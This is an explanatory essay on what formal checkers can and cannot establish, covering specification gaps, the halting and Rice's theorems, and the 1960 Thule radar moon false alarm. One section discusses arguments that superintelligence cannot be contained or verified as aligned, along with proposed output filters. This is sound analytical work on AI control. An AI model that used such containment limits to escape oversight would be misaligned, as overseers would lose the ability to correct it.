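# Human contextual knowledge and formal analysis: what a code reviewer knows that a checker is not told

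## What a checker establishes and what a reviewer adds

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it. Formal analysis uses programs to examine other programs. A checker takes in code and a specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must do, and it tests or proves whether the code meets that specification. Most software teams rely on both practices, and both can catch mistakes before they reach users. A reviewer can also draw on context, which is knowledge of the system's purpose, history, users and surroundings that is in neither the code nor the specification.

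A well-known argument about the limits of automation starts from this difference. According to this argument, a check is only as good as what people have written down for it, and people cannot write down everything a good reviewer knows. Judging the argument first requires knowing what a "pass" means, which varies a good deal between kinds of checker.

### Tests, static analysis and proof

A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the answer from an oracle. An oracle is any independent way to tell whether an answer is right, such as a known result or a sum worked out by hand. A passing test shows only that the program gave the right answer on that input. *What is a "Specification"?* (2021), from the programming newsletter Computer Things, gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. One test requires the answer 3 for the list 1,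 3, 2. A function that returns the largest absolute value also passes this test, but for the list −5, 2 it would return 5, which is not in the list. Further tests would rule out that mistake but could still miss others. On this view, a test is part of a specification, and the full specification may exist only in the programmer's head.

Static analysis examines code without running it. The analyser replaces the program's actual values with a coarser description that is quicker to explore, so it can cover many possible runs at once, sometimes all of them. *Static Analysis*, a University of Maryland slide lecture, describes an analysis that checks whether text from an outside source can reach a place where the program treats it as a formatting instruction. An attacker could use such text to crash the program or write to its memory. The analyser labels outside text "tainted", gives every variable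 an unknown label, and turns each assignment into a constraint, so if x receives its value from y, x must be at least as tainted as y. The analyser issues a warning if no choice of labels satisfies all the constraints.

Some of these warnings are false alarms, meaning the code they flag is acceptable. Suppose a variable first holds text from the network, and the program then overwrites it with the fixed word "hello!" and prints that. An analyser that keeps a single label for each variable will warn anyway. A sound analysis gives some false alarms because it never misses a violation of its stated property, so if it gives no warning, the code is free of that fault. Many tools give up soundness to reduce false alarms, so a lack of warnings from them is weaker evidence that the code is free of the fault.

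Every tool checks properties that somebody chose in advance, usually the same ones for all programs. According to Kellogg's lecture slides, *Static Analysis*, such tools are good at finding buffer overruns, null pointers, resource leaks, data races and other faults that come from breaking "simple, mechanical design rules". They will not come with rules specific to one business, such as how a particular shop handles refunds.

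Machine-checked proof can handle properties of that kind. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that proof assistants such as Rocq, Isabelle and Lean let a programmer write a specification for a piece of code and then prove that the code always meets it, even in odd cases that nobody thought to test. Such proofs have also held up in practice. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware on behalf of all the others. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defect in about 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed the proof in 2009, while defects did turn up in parts of the kernel that the proof doesn't cover.

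A functional correctness defect, however, is by definition a departure from the specification. The seL4 project cautions that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". In the stock example, a programmer specifies that a sorting routine's output must be in increasing order but forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input. The computer scientist John Regehr counts this among the famous faulty specifications. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

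Amster and colleagues also used 182 deliberately damaged variants of textbook programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. In each variant, the formal specification disagrees with the English description, yet the checker accepts all 182. Passing the checker was a condition for inclusion in the collection, so the number doesn't show how often such mismatches arise in ordinary work. It does show that a checker can accept a valid proof without warning that the specification and the description disagree.

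### What a reviewer does

Google requires a review and three approvals for almost every change to its code, though one person can often give all three. Another engineer confirms that the change is appropriate and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the code confirms that the change belongs there, and someone trained in the company's conventions for the programming language confirms that it follows them. Owners also ask whether their team has the expertise to maintain the new code, which they can't learn from reading the code because it depends on who works there. Google's engineers say that static analysis and automated tests have reduced the need for people to check correctness, and they care more about whether others will understand a change over time.

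In the observational study *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025), a researcher sat beside ten developers at a multinational company and asked them to think aloud through 34 real reviews. About 27% of what the researchers categorized was orientation, in which reviewers worked out who wrote the change, which part of the system it touched and what problem it was meant to solve. The rest was analysis of the code and decisions about what to do next. One reviewer saw the author's name, remembered that this colleague had looked after the firmware test framework for years, and concluded that the change would come with tests, which was a sensible use of context but still a guess about the colleague.

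Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews for *Code Review Comprehension*. In 23 of them, the reviewer first gathered context, mostly from the title and description of the change and from the record of the problem behind it. The reviewers then compared the code with a version they had expected, and sometimes with one they would have thought ideal. One reviewer read a title that announced a counter for "lazy loads" (data that a program fetches only when it needs it), expected the author to count them per request and log the count, and then found code that did so. This reviewer had in effect drafted an informal specification before reading the code. Most participants had been recommended as great reviewers, so the study describes careful practice rather than average practice.

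Context matters because code alone often doesn't show whether it is correct. PVS-Studio's *What static analysis cannot find* (2023) gives the example of a function that multiplies one number by the sine of another. The programmer may have meant the cosine, but neither an analyser nor a person who sees only the function can tell. Teammates may well know what the formula is for. PVS-Studio sells a static analyser, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

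### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. Barry Boehm defined both terms in 1984, and lecture slides from UC Irvine pair his definitions with the questions "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" Boehm's formal definition of validation is narrower than the second question because it covers only whether the finished software complies with its requirements, which may themselves be wrong. The broader question is the one that matters for a specification, so here verification means checking whether the code meets the specification, and validation means checking whether the specification is what people wanted.

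Their intent is what they wanted, whether or not they wrote it down, and the specification gap is the difference between that intent and the specification. Even a short request can leave such a gap. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Each reading has its own specification, and a programmer could prove a program correct for either. Lahiri concludes that only the user can determine whether a specification is right.

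Tests do not remove the difficulty, because somebody has to choose them too. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a specification that passed all its positive and negative tests but accepted none of the inputs the program had to handle. A proof that the program meets this specification would guarantee nothing about those inputs.

The seL4 developers check whether the code meets its specification separately from whether the specification is right. They test code that they have already proved correct, and part of this work, which they describe as "testing the specification", helps to confirm that the kernel's interface is what they intended. If one of those tests failed, the proof would still hold, but the developers would have to revisit the specification.

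### A refund that passes the check

The following example is constructed. An online shop has a routine that pays refunds, and a programmer has proved that it never refunds more than the customer paid. For any order, let *p* stand for what the customer paid and *r* for everything the shop has refunded so far, each split between card and voucher. The specification is

*r*(card) + *r*(voucher) ≤ *p*(card) + *p*(voucher).

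A customer pays for an order of 100 with a voucher worth 60 and puts the remaining 40 on a card. The customer then returns goods worth 70, and the routine refunds 70 to the card. Since 70 + 0 is less than 40 + 60, the refund meets the specification, and the proof covers every order, including this one. A static analyser would find none of the faults it looks for. A test suite in which every customer pays by a single method would also pass.

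The routine has refunded 70 to a card that the firm charged only 40. A reviewer who reads the change objects because she knows that the firm may not refund a card more than it charged. She may have read the firm's agreement with its card processor, or she may remember the trouble after an earlier mistake. A colleague who has never heard of the rule could read the same code just as carefully and approve it.

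Once she has spoken up, the remedy is short:

*r*(card) ≤ *p*(card).

The order record already contains both amounts, and the new condition is a single comparison. Once the specification includes it, nobody can prove the old routine correct, because the order above is a counterexample. A repaired routine would return 40 to the card and 30 to the voucher, and the programmer could prove that it respects the limit for every order, which the reviewer could not establish by reading. The checker could have applied the rule from the start, but nobody had included it in the specification, and the first formula gives no indication that a second is missing.

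The longer specification is still incomplete. A routine that never refunds anybody satisfies both conditions, much as the empty list satisfies the careless specification of sorting. Most people would notice this omission immediately because they know what refunds are for, but fewer people know the card rule.

### The argument in steps

The argument behind the example has four steps.

1. A checker's verdict is relative to a specification. A pass means that the code has the stated property, and leaves open every property that nobody stated.
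2. Reviewers judge changes partly by context, which lies outside the specification.
3. Some of that context resists translation into a formal specification.
4. So a passed check cannot replace the reviewer's judgement.

None of the steps relies on undecidability, the fact that for some yes-or-no questions no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. PVS-Studio likewise lists missing information about intent and the limits of computation as separate weaknesses of its tools.

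Hardly anyone disputes the first step, which follows from what a checker is and which the seL4 project states about its own proofs. The second has good support as a description of what reviewers do. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of the order in which people review files, cites earlier research that found reviewers most needed to know the reason for a change and relied more on their own knowledge of the code than on records such as its defect history. It is less clear how often this knowledge decides the outcome. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed one reviewer who said he trusts the automated tests when a change is really big, and in such a case the human review adds little to the tests.

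The argument depends most on its third step, which is disputed. Without it, one could answer the first two steps by writing the missing knowledge down. That works for the card rule, so the refund example supports the first two steps but not the third. "Resists" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that writing context down is difficult or only that it is expensive. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, a company that sells formal methods, opens with this distinction and imagines warehouses of mathematicians proving a large compiler correct within a year because aliens have demanded it. If some context is tacit, so that people show it in what they do but cannot fully put it into words, money may not help. If writing it out only takes many hours of skilled work, the third step could weaken as that work gets cheaper.

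The conclusion also has opponents. Kleppmann, in *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, argues that careful manual review uses up much of the time that AI-written code saves, and that people can use the code without looking at it if an AI system also proves it correct. Lahiri adds that many developers already accept AI-written code with little or no review, and he regards formal specifications as the only scalable check that remains. But he still relies on the user to say whether a specification is right. On that view, people stop reading the code but still have to judge the specification. The two sides may therefore disagree less than they seem to, depending on whether the "reviewer's judgement" in the fourth step means judgement of the code or of what the code is for.

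## What undecidability rules out, for machines and for people

A checker can fail to settle a question because it lacks a relevant fact, or because the question is undecidable, in which case more facts won't help. If people could answer undecidable questions, reviewers would have an advantage over checkers that no specification could remove. Neither of the two main theorems supports the idea that they can, and both theorems are narrower than they first sound.

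### The halting theorem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops instead of running forever. No single program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. This result, the halting theorem, goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work. The proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose H takes the text of any program p and any input x. H always stops, and it outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p runs forever.
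2. Use H to write another program, D. D takes the text of a program p and runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
3. If H outputs "yes", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "no", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "yes" for this case, D runs forever, so H was wrong. If H outputs "no", D stops, and H was wrong again.

So H cannot exist. The proof produces a different D for each proposed H, rather than one program that defeats every checker. A programmer could add a special rule to H to deal with D, but the amended H would have a new D of its own.

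For any one program and input, the question of whether the program halts has a correct answer. Either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives that answer, though people may not know which. Only a question that covers infinitely many cases can be undecidable. People and tools can tell, without running them, whether a great many programs will halt, and can even do so for whole families of programs. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, a newsletter explainer, describes the common misreading that nobody can tell whether a program will halt without running it.

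The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat itself forever, so in principle one could decide whether it halts by watching for a repeated state. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reply that this is little help to an engineer. A machine with *M* bits of memory has 2^*M* states, which for a million bits is a number with more than 300,000 digits.

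### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same limit applies to almost every question about what programs compute. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives an exact statement, which runs as follows in slightly different notation. Number all programs, and let *f*ₓ be the function that program *x* computes. On some inputs *f*ₓ may have no value, because the program runs forever. Let *P* be a set that contains at least one of these functions but not all of them. Then the set

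*S* = { *x* : *f*ₓ is in *P* }

is undecidable, so no program can take an arbitrary *x* and always determine correctly whether *f*ₓ is in *P*.

The proof turns a program that decides *P* into one that decides halting. Suppose that the function with no value on any input, computed by a program that always runs forever, lies outside *P*. (If it lies inside, the same argument works for the functions outside *P*.) Let F be a program whose function is in *P*. To find out whether a program M halts on input *i*, we write a new program that runs M on *i*, ignores the result and then behaves like F. If M halts, the new program computes the same function as F, which is in *P*. If M runs forever, the new program never reaches F, so its function has no values and is outside *P*. Anyone who could decide *P* could therefore decide halting.

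Whether a program sorts every list correctly is a question of this kind. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, many of which are easy to answer. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. The theorem also does not cover how long a program takes, since two programs can compute the same function at different speeds.

### How tools live with the limit

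A checker that handled every program, always stopped, needed no help, never missed a violation and never gave a false alarm would decide the property it checks. No program can do that for an undecidable property, so toolmakers have to give up at least one of these five features, and different tools give up different ones.

A sound analysis can give false alarms, and how many it gives depends on how coarsely it describes the program. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, trained a small neural network that was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both its inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A sound method passed whole ranges of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and calculated a lower bound on the output. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region, but for the whole region it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. The question is decidable for a network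 this small, so the weak guarantee came from the coarse ranges or from the network itself. The network was right at only 95% of the points on a grid, so the property may actually have failed somewhere.

Other tools miss some bugs. They may replace the question with a smaller one, such as whether a program stops within ten steps, which a checker can settle by running the program for ten steps. A tool that explores the first million steps of a run can find every fault in them with no false alarms, but it will miss any fault that occurs later.

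Some tools require the programmer to supply annotations. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, *a* and *b*, repeatedly replaces the pair with *b* and the remainder of *a* divided by *b*, until *b* is zero. The remainder is never negative and is always smaller than *b*, so the loop must end. In Dafny, a programmer can specify *b* as the quantity that shrinks, and the checker then only has to confirm that each round makes it smaller. If the programmer can't find such a quantity, the checker doesn't guarantee that the loop ends.

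Language designers can also exclude the difficult programs. If a language allows only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they start, every program in it halts, but nobody can write a server in it that runs until someone switches it off. The newsletter explainer suggests that Rust might be unnecessary if a checker could decide whether any C program uses memory safely. Rust's compiler enforces strict rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of memory, and it rejects some safe programs along with the unsafe ones.

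Finding a formal proof may take ingenuity and luck, but checking a finished one is decidable. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that a formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A proof checker tests whether each step in a finite list follows by a fixed rule. A program could also search for proofs by generating every possible text in order of length and checking each one. It would find a proof if one existed, and otherwise it would run forever.

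A decidable problem can still take a lot of computing power to solve. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the AI company Anthropic generated. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The claim that programmers do better

Eric Holloway argues in Mind Matters' *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer’s Halting Problem* that people seem to be better than algorithms at telling whether programs halt. He concedes that he couldn't do this for every program, because he could write one that searches for the solution to a problem he can't solve, and he wouldn't know whether it would halt. But he points out that it is very hard to prove formally that even simple programs halt, while programmers routinely write complex programs that must halt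 to succeed. He concludes that programmers have an ability nobody has managed to turn into an algorithm.

This compares how people do on programs they choose with how algorithms do on all programs. Programmers write code that they can follow, with loops that go through a list or count down to zero, and a reviewer who can't follow a colleague's loop may well send it back. Algorithms also do well on code like that. Dafny, for example, can often work out automatically which quantity shrinks with each pass through a loop.

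People do much worse on programs that nobody designed to be easy, and such programs can be very short. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a plain version, in which the number of primes up to *n* is within roughly the square root of *n* of what it would be if each whole number *x* above 1 had a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime.

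In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias published an equivalent statement that doesn't mention primes. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of the divisors of *n*, and let H(*n*) be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if σ(*n*) ≤ H(*n*) + exp(H(*n*)) · ln(H(*n*)) for every positive whole number *n*. For *n* = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A program can look for an exception:

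```
n = 2
while σ(n) ≤ H(n) + exp(H(n)) · ln(H(n)):
    n = n + 1
stop
```

The program calculates both sides to as many decimal places as the comparison needs. It halts only if it finds a number that breaks the inequality, which would mean the Riemann hypothesis is false. Running it could never show that it goes on forever. If a programmer put a division by zero after the loop, a sound analyser that could not prove the hypothesis would have to warn about the division. Before November 2026, no reviewer could have said whether that warning was a false alarm.

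On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Dozens of people compiled it within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and several independent proof checkers accepted it. Two separate tools also confirmed that the theorem is exactly the one stated in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which a proof checker can't do by itself. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows *a*, *b* and *c* to all be zero.

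So the four-line program never halts. The halting theorem does not rule out proving this about a single program. But human insight alone had not settled the question in 167 years, and Aaronson expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas in the proof for themselves.

Holloway also makes a more abstract argument. A sceptic in his article applies the halting proof to him by proposing a program that does the opposite of whatever he predicts. Holloway answers with an imaginary algorithm that can consult an infinite table showing which ordinary programs halt. This algorithm would be right about all of them, yet a special program that consulted the same table could still defeat it. So a person's defeat by a special program doesn't prove that the person lacks such a table. His logic is correct, but it shows only that the halting theorem alone cannot refute him. He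 still needs evidence that people outperform every algorithm, a claim his sceptic grants only for the sake of argument. When reviewers follow a method they could write down, the theorem applies to them, because a computer could follow the same method.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds exceed machines. For any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic and whose rules a computer can apply, Gödel showed how to construct a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose held that a mathematician can see that this sentence is true, so no such system captures everything a mathematician can do. The usual reply is that the mathematician sees only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. The system cannot prove its own consistency,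 but nobody has shown that people can establish the consistency of whatever system would describe their own reasoning.

### Rice's theorem and AI safety

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same theorems to argue that totally containing a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, is impossible in principle. The core of the argument is that, for any program that does nothing unsafe itself, one can write a second program that runs the first to the end and then does something unsafe. The second program is unsafe exactly if the first one halts, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program is unsafe would solve the halting problem.

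Soon afterwards, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the mathematics but objects that engineers want to know about particular programs rather than arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has been proved.

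Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligence will contain a program that includes every program a universal computer could run. Such a system could receive arbitrary programs as input, so even for one fixed system, no procedure could tell for every input what the system will do. CSER replies that engineers need not build an AI system that runs arbitrary programs, and doubts that such a system would deserve to be called superintelligent.

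Another reply doesn't depend on how the AI system works inside. An operating-system kernel runs other people's programs, and the seL4 proof holds whatever those programs compute. Its developers only had to prove how the kernel responds to the programs, without predicting the programs themselves. A proof of this kind can show that a program will never write to a certain part of memory. Proving that the program will never do harm would first require defining harm in terms the kernel can detect, and that difficulty has nothing to do with Rice's theorem.

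Gumbau Mezquita goes beyond the 2021 paper by considering systems that rewrite themselves. He calls a system an artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it can carry out any computation and keep modifying itself. He proves that no algorithm can tell whether such systems, certified safe now, will still be safe after their next modification. He allows that people can verify one fixed system at one moment, but concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

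That claim goes too far when applied to individual systems. A program that rewrites itself every night to print a number one higher than before never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will only ever print a number. Designers of a more useful system could let it install a new version only after a fixed checker had accepted a proof that the version was safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof for the recipient to check, among the measures that sacrifice something, such as generality or speed. He may be right, but the size of the sacrifice depends on how many worthwhile changes have a proof that someone can find, which Rice's theorem doesn't determine.

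Agarwal is more careful about scope. She notes that current language models have limited context and numerical precision, so strictly speaking, Rice's theorem does not apply to them. For these models she relies on the result that verifying certain properties of neural networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case as the networks grow. She adds that a fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs and so cannot certify behaviour on infinitely many. From these two arguments she concludes that no fast procedure can certify every aligned system (one that behaves as intended) and reject every misaligned one.

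Her second argument holds for a tester who sees only outputs, but not for a checker that reads the program. In her illustration, a system is defined by a single number θ. It outputs 1 for every input above θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. However many inputs a tester tries, some aligned system and some misaligned one, both with θ close to 0.05, will give the same outputs on all of them. Anyone who can read θ can tell whether the system is aligned by comparing θ with 0.05. She herself mentions that people can prove a sorting algorithm correct for every admissible list.

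Because of Rice's theorem, Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished system. For instance, if a system always halts, engineers can add a filter that tests each output with a "judge" function and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. This design guarantees that the combined system's output passes the test on every input. They write that defining the judge function remains difficult in practice.

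### Two independent limits

The filter removes the problem of undecidability but doesn't affect the problem of specification. The two problems can occur separately or together, as these examples show. Each question in the table covers all cases of its kind, because a question about a single case is always decidable.

| | Relevant context stated | Relevant context not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | Does a finished formal proof establish a given theorem? The checker has the proof, the theorem and the rules of logic. | Does a settings file keep customer records for too long? This takes one comparison, but nobody has written down that the firm promised to delete records after 30 days. |
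| Undecidable | Does a program halt on a given input? The program and the input determine the answer completely. | Does a program ever pass on information that its users regard as private? No procedure can trace what every program will do, and nobody has listed what the users regard as private. |

Even if a checker had Holloway's infinite table and could settle every question about every ordinary program, it would still accept the faulty refund routine, because the routine meets its specification. Writing down everything a firm's staff knew about their customers, contracts and equipment would not make halting decidable, because the halting problem is fully specified without those facts.

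A reviewer's advantage comes from the right-hand column of the table. If she knows about the 30-day promise, she can reject the settings file at a glance. She has no such advantage in the bottom row, where she, like the toolmakers, has to settle for checking particular programs, insist on simpler code or accept some mistakes.

### A sensor that never reads above 125 degrees

In daily work, either of the two limits can cause a false alarm. In this constructed example, a program reads an engine's temperature in whole degrees, multiplies it by 500 for later calculations, and stores the result in 16 bits, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. The reading also arrives as a 16-bit number, so a sound analyser has to allow for readings up to 65,535. It warns that the multiplication may overflow, meaning that the result may be too large to store.

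A reviewer dismisses the warning because she knows that the sensor never reads above 125 degrees, and 125 × 500 is only 62,500. The warning is still correct, since a reading of 132 would overflow. Undecidability has nothing to do with it. Even a checker with unlimited powers would have to warn about this code, because the sensor's limit of 125 appears nowhere in the program.

Once the reviewer writes the fact down, it becomes an assumption that the checker can use:

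*t* ≤ 125.

The analyser now calculates that the result lies between 0 and 62,500, and the warning disappears. It can also use the limit elsewhere in the program, whereas her dismissal dealt with a single warning and did not record the reason.

In the code, this assumption looks much like the annotation on Euclid's loop, but the checker has to accept the limit on *t* without proof, whereas it can confirm from the code that *b* shrinks in every round. A more capable checker might not have needed the loop annotation at all. The programmer could avoid relying on the assumption about *t* by adding a line that replaces any reading above 125 with 125, much as Melo and colleagues suggest forcing a network's output to lie between 0 and 1. The checker could then prove that the multiplication never overflows, but the program would report 125 degrees for any hotter engine.

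Without that line, safety depends on the sensor. If a mechanic later fits one that reads up to 150 degrees, neither the code nor the proof changes. At 150 degrees the multiplication gives 75,000, which wraps around to 9,464 in 16 bits, and the program treats the engine as if it were at about 19 degrees.

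## The gap between a proof and the world

No checker can determine from the engine program's code whether the real sensor stays below 125 degrees. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) builds a general argument on gaps like this one. Brian Cantwell Smith wrote it for a congress of physicians who wanted to prevent nuclear war, when the United States was planning a missile defence, nicknamed Star Wars, that would need at least ten million lines of code. He argued that people should not feel safer even if programmers proved all such software correct.

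### What a proof compares

Designers begin with a model, a simplified picture of the system's surroundings, and write the program in its terms. Some traffic lights, for example, detect waiting vehicles by the metal in them. In their designers' model, everything on the road contains plenty of metal and crosses the junction at a reasonable speed. But bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger the detectors, and Smith once saw the cross traffic get a green light while a slow tractor was only halfway across.

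Leaving things out is unavoidable. A program that calculates drug doses may use a patient's weight and ignore their taste in music, and it would be useless if it tried to include everything. But the drug acts on the whole patient, so its effect can depend on something the designers left out.

Programmers write the specification in the same terms as the program. If both assume that vehicles contain plenty of metal, the proof succeeds but the cyclist still waits. Smith wanted computer scientists to say that such a proof establishes "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", since it shows only that two descriptions agree. Logicians have a precise theory of how a description relates to a simplified picture, but according to Smith, nobody had a theory of how the picture relates to the world.

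His first example needs no world at all. A programmer wants to split a number *C* into two factors and writes the specification

*A* × *B* = *C*.

She proves that her program meets it, tries the program on 14 and expects 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. In fact it always returns 1 and the number itself, which satisfies the specification every time. She wanted other factors but forgot to say so, and the obvious repair is

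*A* ≠ 1, *B* ≠ 1 and *A* × *B* = *C*.

A program that returns −1 and −14 meets this version, and she doesn't want that either.

Smith's example can be taken further. If she requires both factors to be greater than 1, only 2 and 7 remain for 14, but no program can meet the specification for 13, because 13 is prime. She would discover this mistake when her attempt at a proof failed. The two earlier specifications allowed too much, yet their proofs succeeded. Proving is therefore a good way to find a specification that demands the impossible, but a poor way to find one that demands too little. What the program should do with 13 depends on why someone wants the factors.

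Smith saw value in proofs. Trying to construct one forces programmers to state their assumptions, and he wrote that they often find simple mistakes along the way. In 1985, programmers could prove programs of at most several hundred lines. They have since proved the seL4 kernel, which has 10,000, but Smith's point about the two descriptions does not depend on their length.

### Buying a refrigerator by contract

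Specifications for physical objects are harder to complete than the one for factoring. Smith imagines a company that orders refrigerators from a supplier and wants a contract precise enough that anything meeting it will be satisfactory. The first draft requires an inside temperature of 3 to 6 degrees Celsius, power consumption of at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below 100 dollars and a volume of half a cubic metre.

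A cold plastic bag might satisfy all of the company's written requirements for a refrigerator. The company also assumes that the refrigerator will be solid, weigh less than a ton, not make a terrible noise and not fire projectiles at whoever opens the door. Nobody would think to write down the last condition, and a human supplier doesn't need to be told. Smith argues that contracts between people work because both sides bring common sense to them, and that no specification can include everything its author wants.

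The draft is also too strict. The temperature can rise above 6 degrees if a customer unplugs the refrigerator, turns it upside down, runs a toaster inside it, takes it into space or spins it at 10,000 revolutions a minute. The company would blame the customer in each case, but the contract does not define proper use. Adding a definition would require describing kitchens, power supplies and people as well as refrigerators.

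Smith's claim that this is impossible is stronger than his example supports. The example shows that a list written from scratch will have gaps, and the gaps he mentions are easy to fill once somebody points them out. Manufacturers also don't start from scratch, because safety standards already record many ways that earlier appliances hurt people. But these standards are based largely on experience, so they help least with the first machine of its kind.

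### The moon over Thule

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System was such a machine. Its first radar station, at Thule in Greenland, went into service at the start of October 1960 to watch for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Ray's declassified *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, written for the US Air Defense Command, describes how it worked. Each of the big search radars swept two flat fans of radio pulses across the sky, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. Computers could use an object's position, distance and speed to estimate its path and predict where it would land to within 300 miles. The results went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada ran jointly from Colorado Springs.

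On 5 October, only days after the station had started work, its radar detected the rising moon in the lower fan, and the alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest level. Twenty minutes later the moon appeared in the upper fan.

A pulse radar works out an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. The search radars had an estimated range of about 2,500 nautical miles, and an echo from that distance comes back in roughly three hundredths of a second. The moon is about 240,000 miles away, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a magazine article from the early 1960s, puts the delay of its echo at 2.6 seconds. If the radar has sent many more pulses by then, it can match the late echo to the wrong pulse and place a distant object much too close. The designers had in effect assumed that anything that returned an echo was near enough to be a missile.

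The Air Force's written requirement of November 1957 called for the system to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric effects, but it didn't mention the moon. Even with a perfect proof that the software met this requirement, the moon would still have set off the alarm. The physics was already known, because US Army engineers had bounced radar signals off the moon in 1946.

The original plan gave Thule a second type of radar to follow single objects and reduce false alarms, but a spending limit had removed it from the first stage, which left the station more vulnerable. Construction of the second radar began in the month of the alarm.

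According to Ray, one reason the officers didn't believe the warning was that the computers had predicted no points of impact. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once secret study for the Defense Department, also report that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, treated the alarm as false. Engineers then changed the system so that echoes from the moon no longer reached the computer.

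Vehicles driving near the antennas also set off alarms, as did test equipment that technicians used to maintain the receivers. Then the growing number of satellites and their fragments caused false alarms in both fans, until a modification in July 1961 dealt with them. The staff fixed each problem quickly, but only after it had occurred.

### How the story grew

Smith gives a different account, in which an informal conference at NORAD considered that international tension was not especially high, that the system was new and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. Smith's source was a book that drew on newspaper reports from December 1960. Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, reports that the Canadian Air Marshal Slemon, who was in charge of NORAD that day, asked where Khrushchev was and was told he was in New York.

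Khrushchev was in New York at the time for a session of the United Nations, but neither declassified account mentions him or supports the more dramatic retellings. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the radar signalled a massive attack with a certainty of 99.9%, a figure that appears in neither account. He does note that the sources disagree about whether the officers stayed calm. Time describes bombers poised on the runways and a "frantic flap" across the continent. Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace site, quotes a 1973 book in which crews fuelled missiles and aircraft took off. The book also calls the radar White Alice, which, according to Ray, was a communications network in Alaska.

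Official historians may have had reasons to make their own side look calm, but those reasons are weaker for a secret study read by defence planners. The detail about impact points also appeared in public early on. Time's *Television Actuals*, a Kennedy-era review of a television reconstruction, mentions more than a hundred objects on the screens for which the computers gave no point of origin and no points of impact. The missing predictions are therefore much better documented than the question about Khrushchev, though he may still have come up in the conversation.

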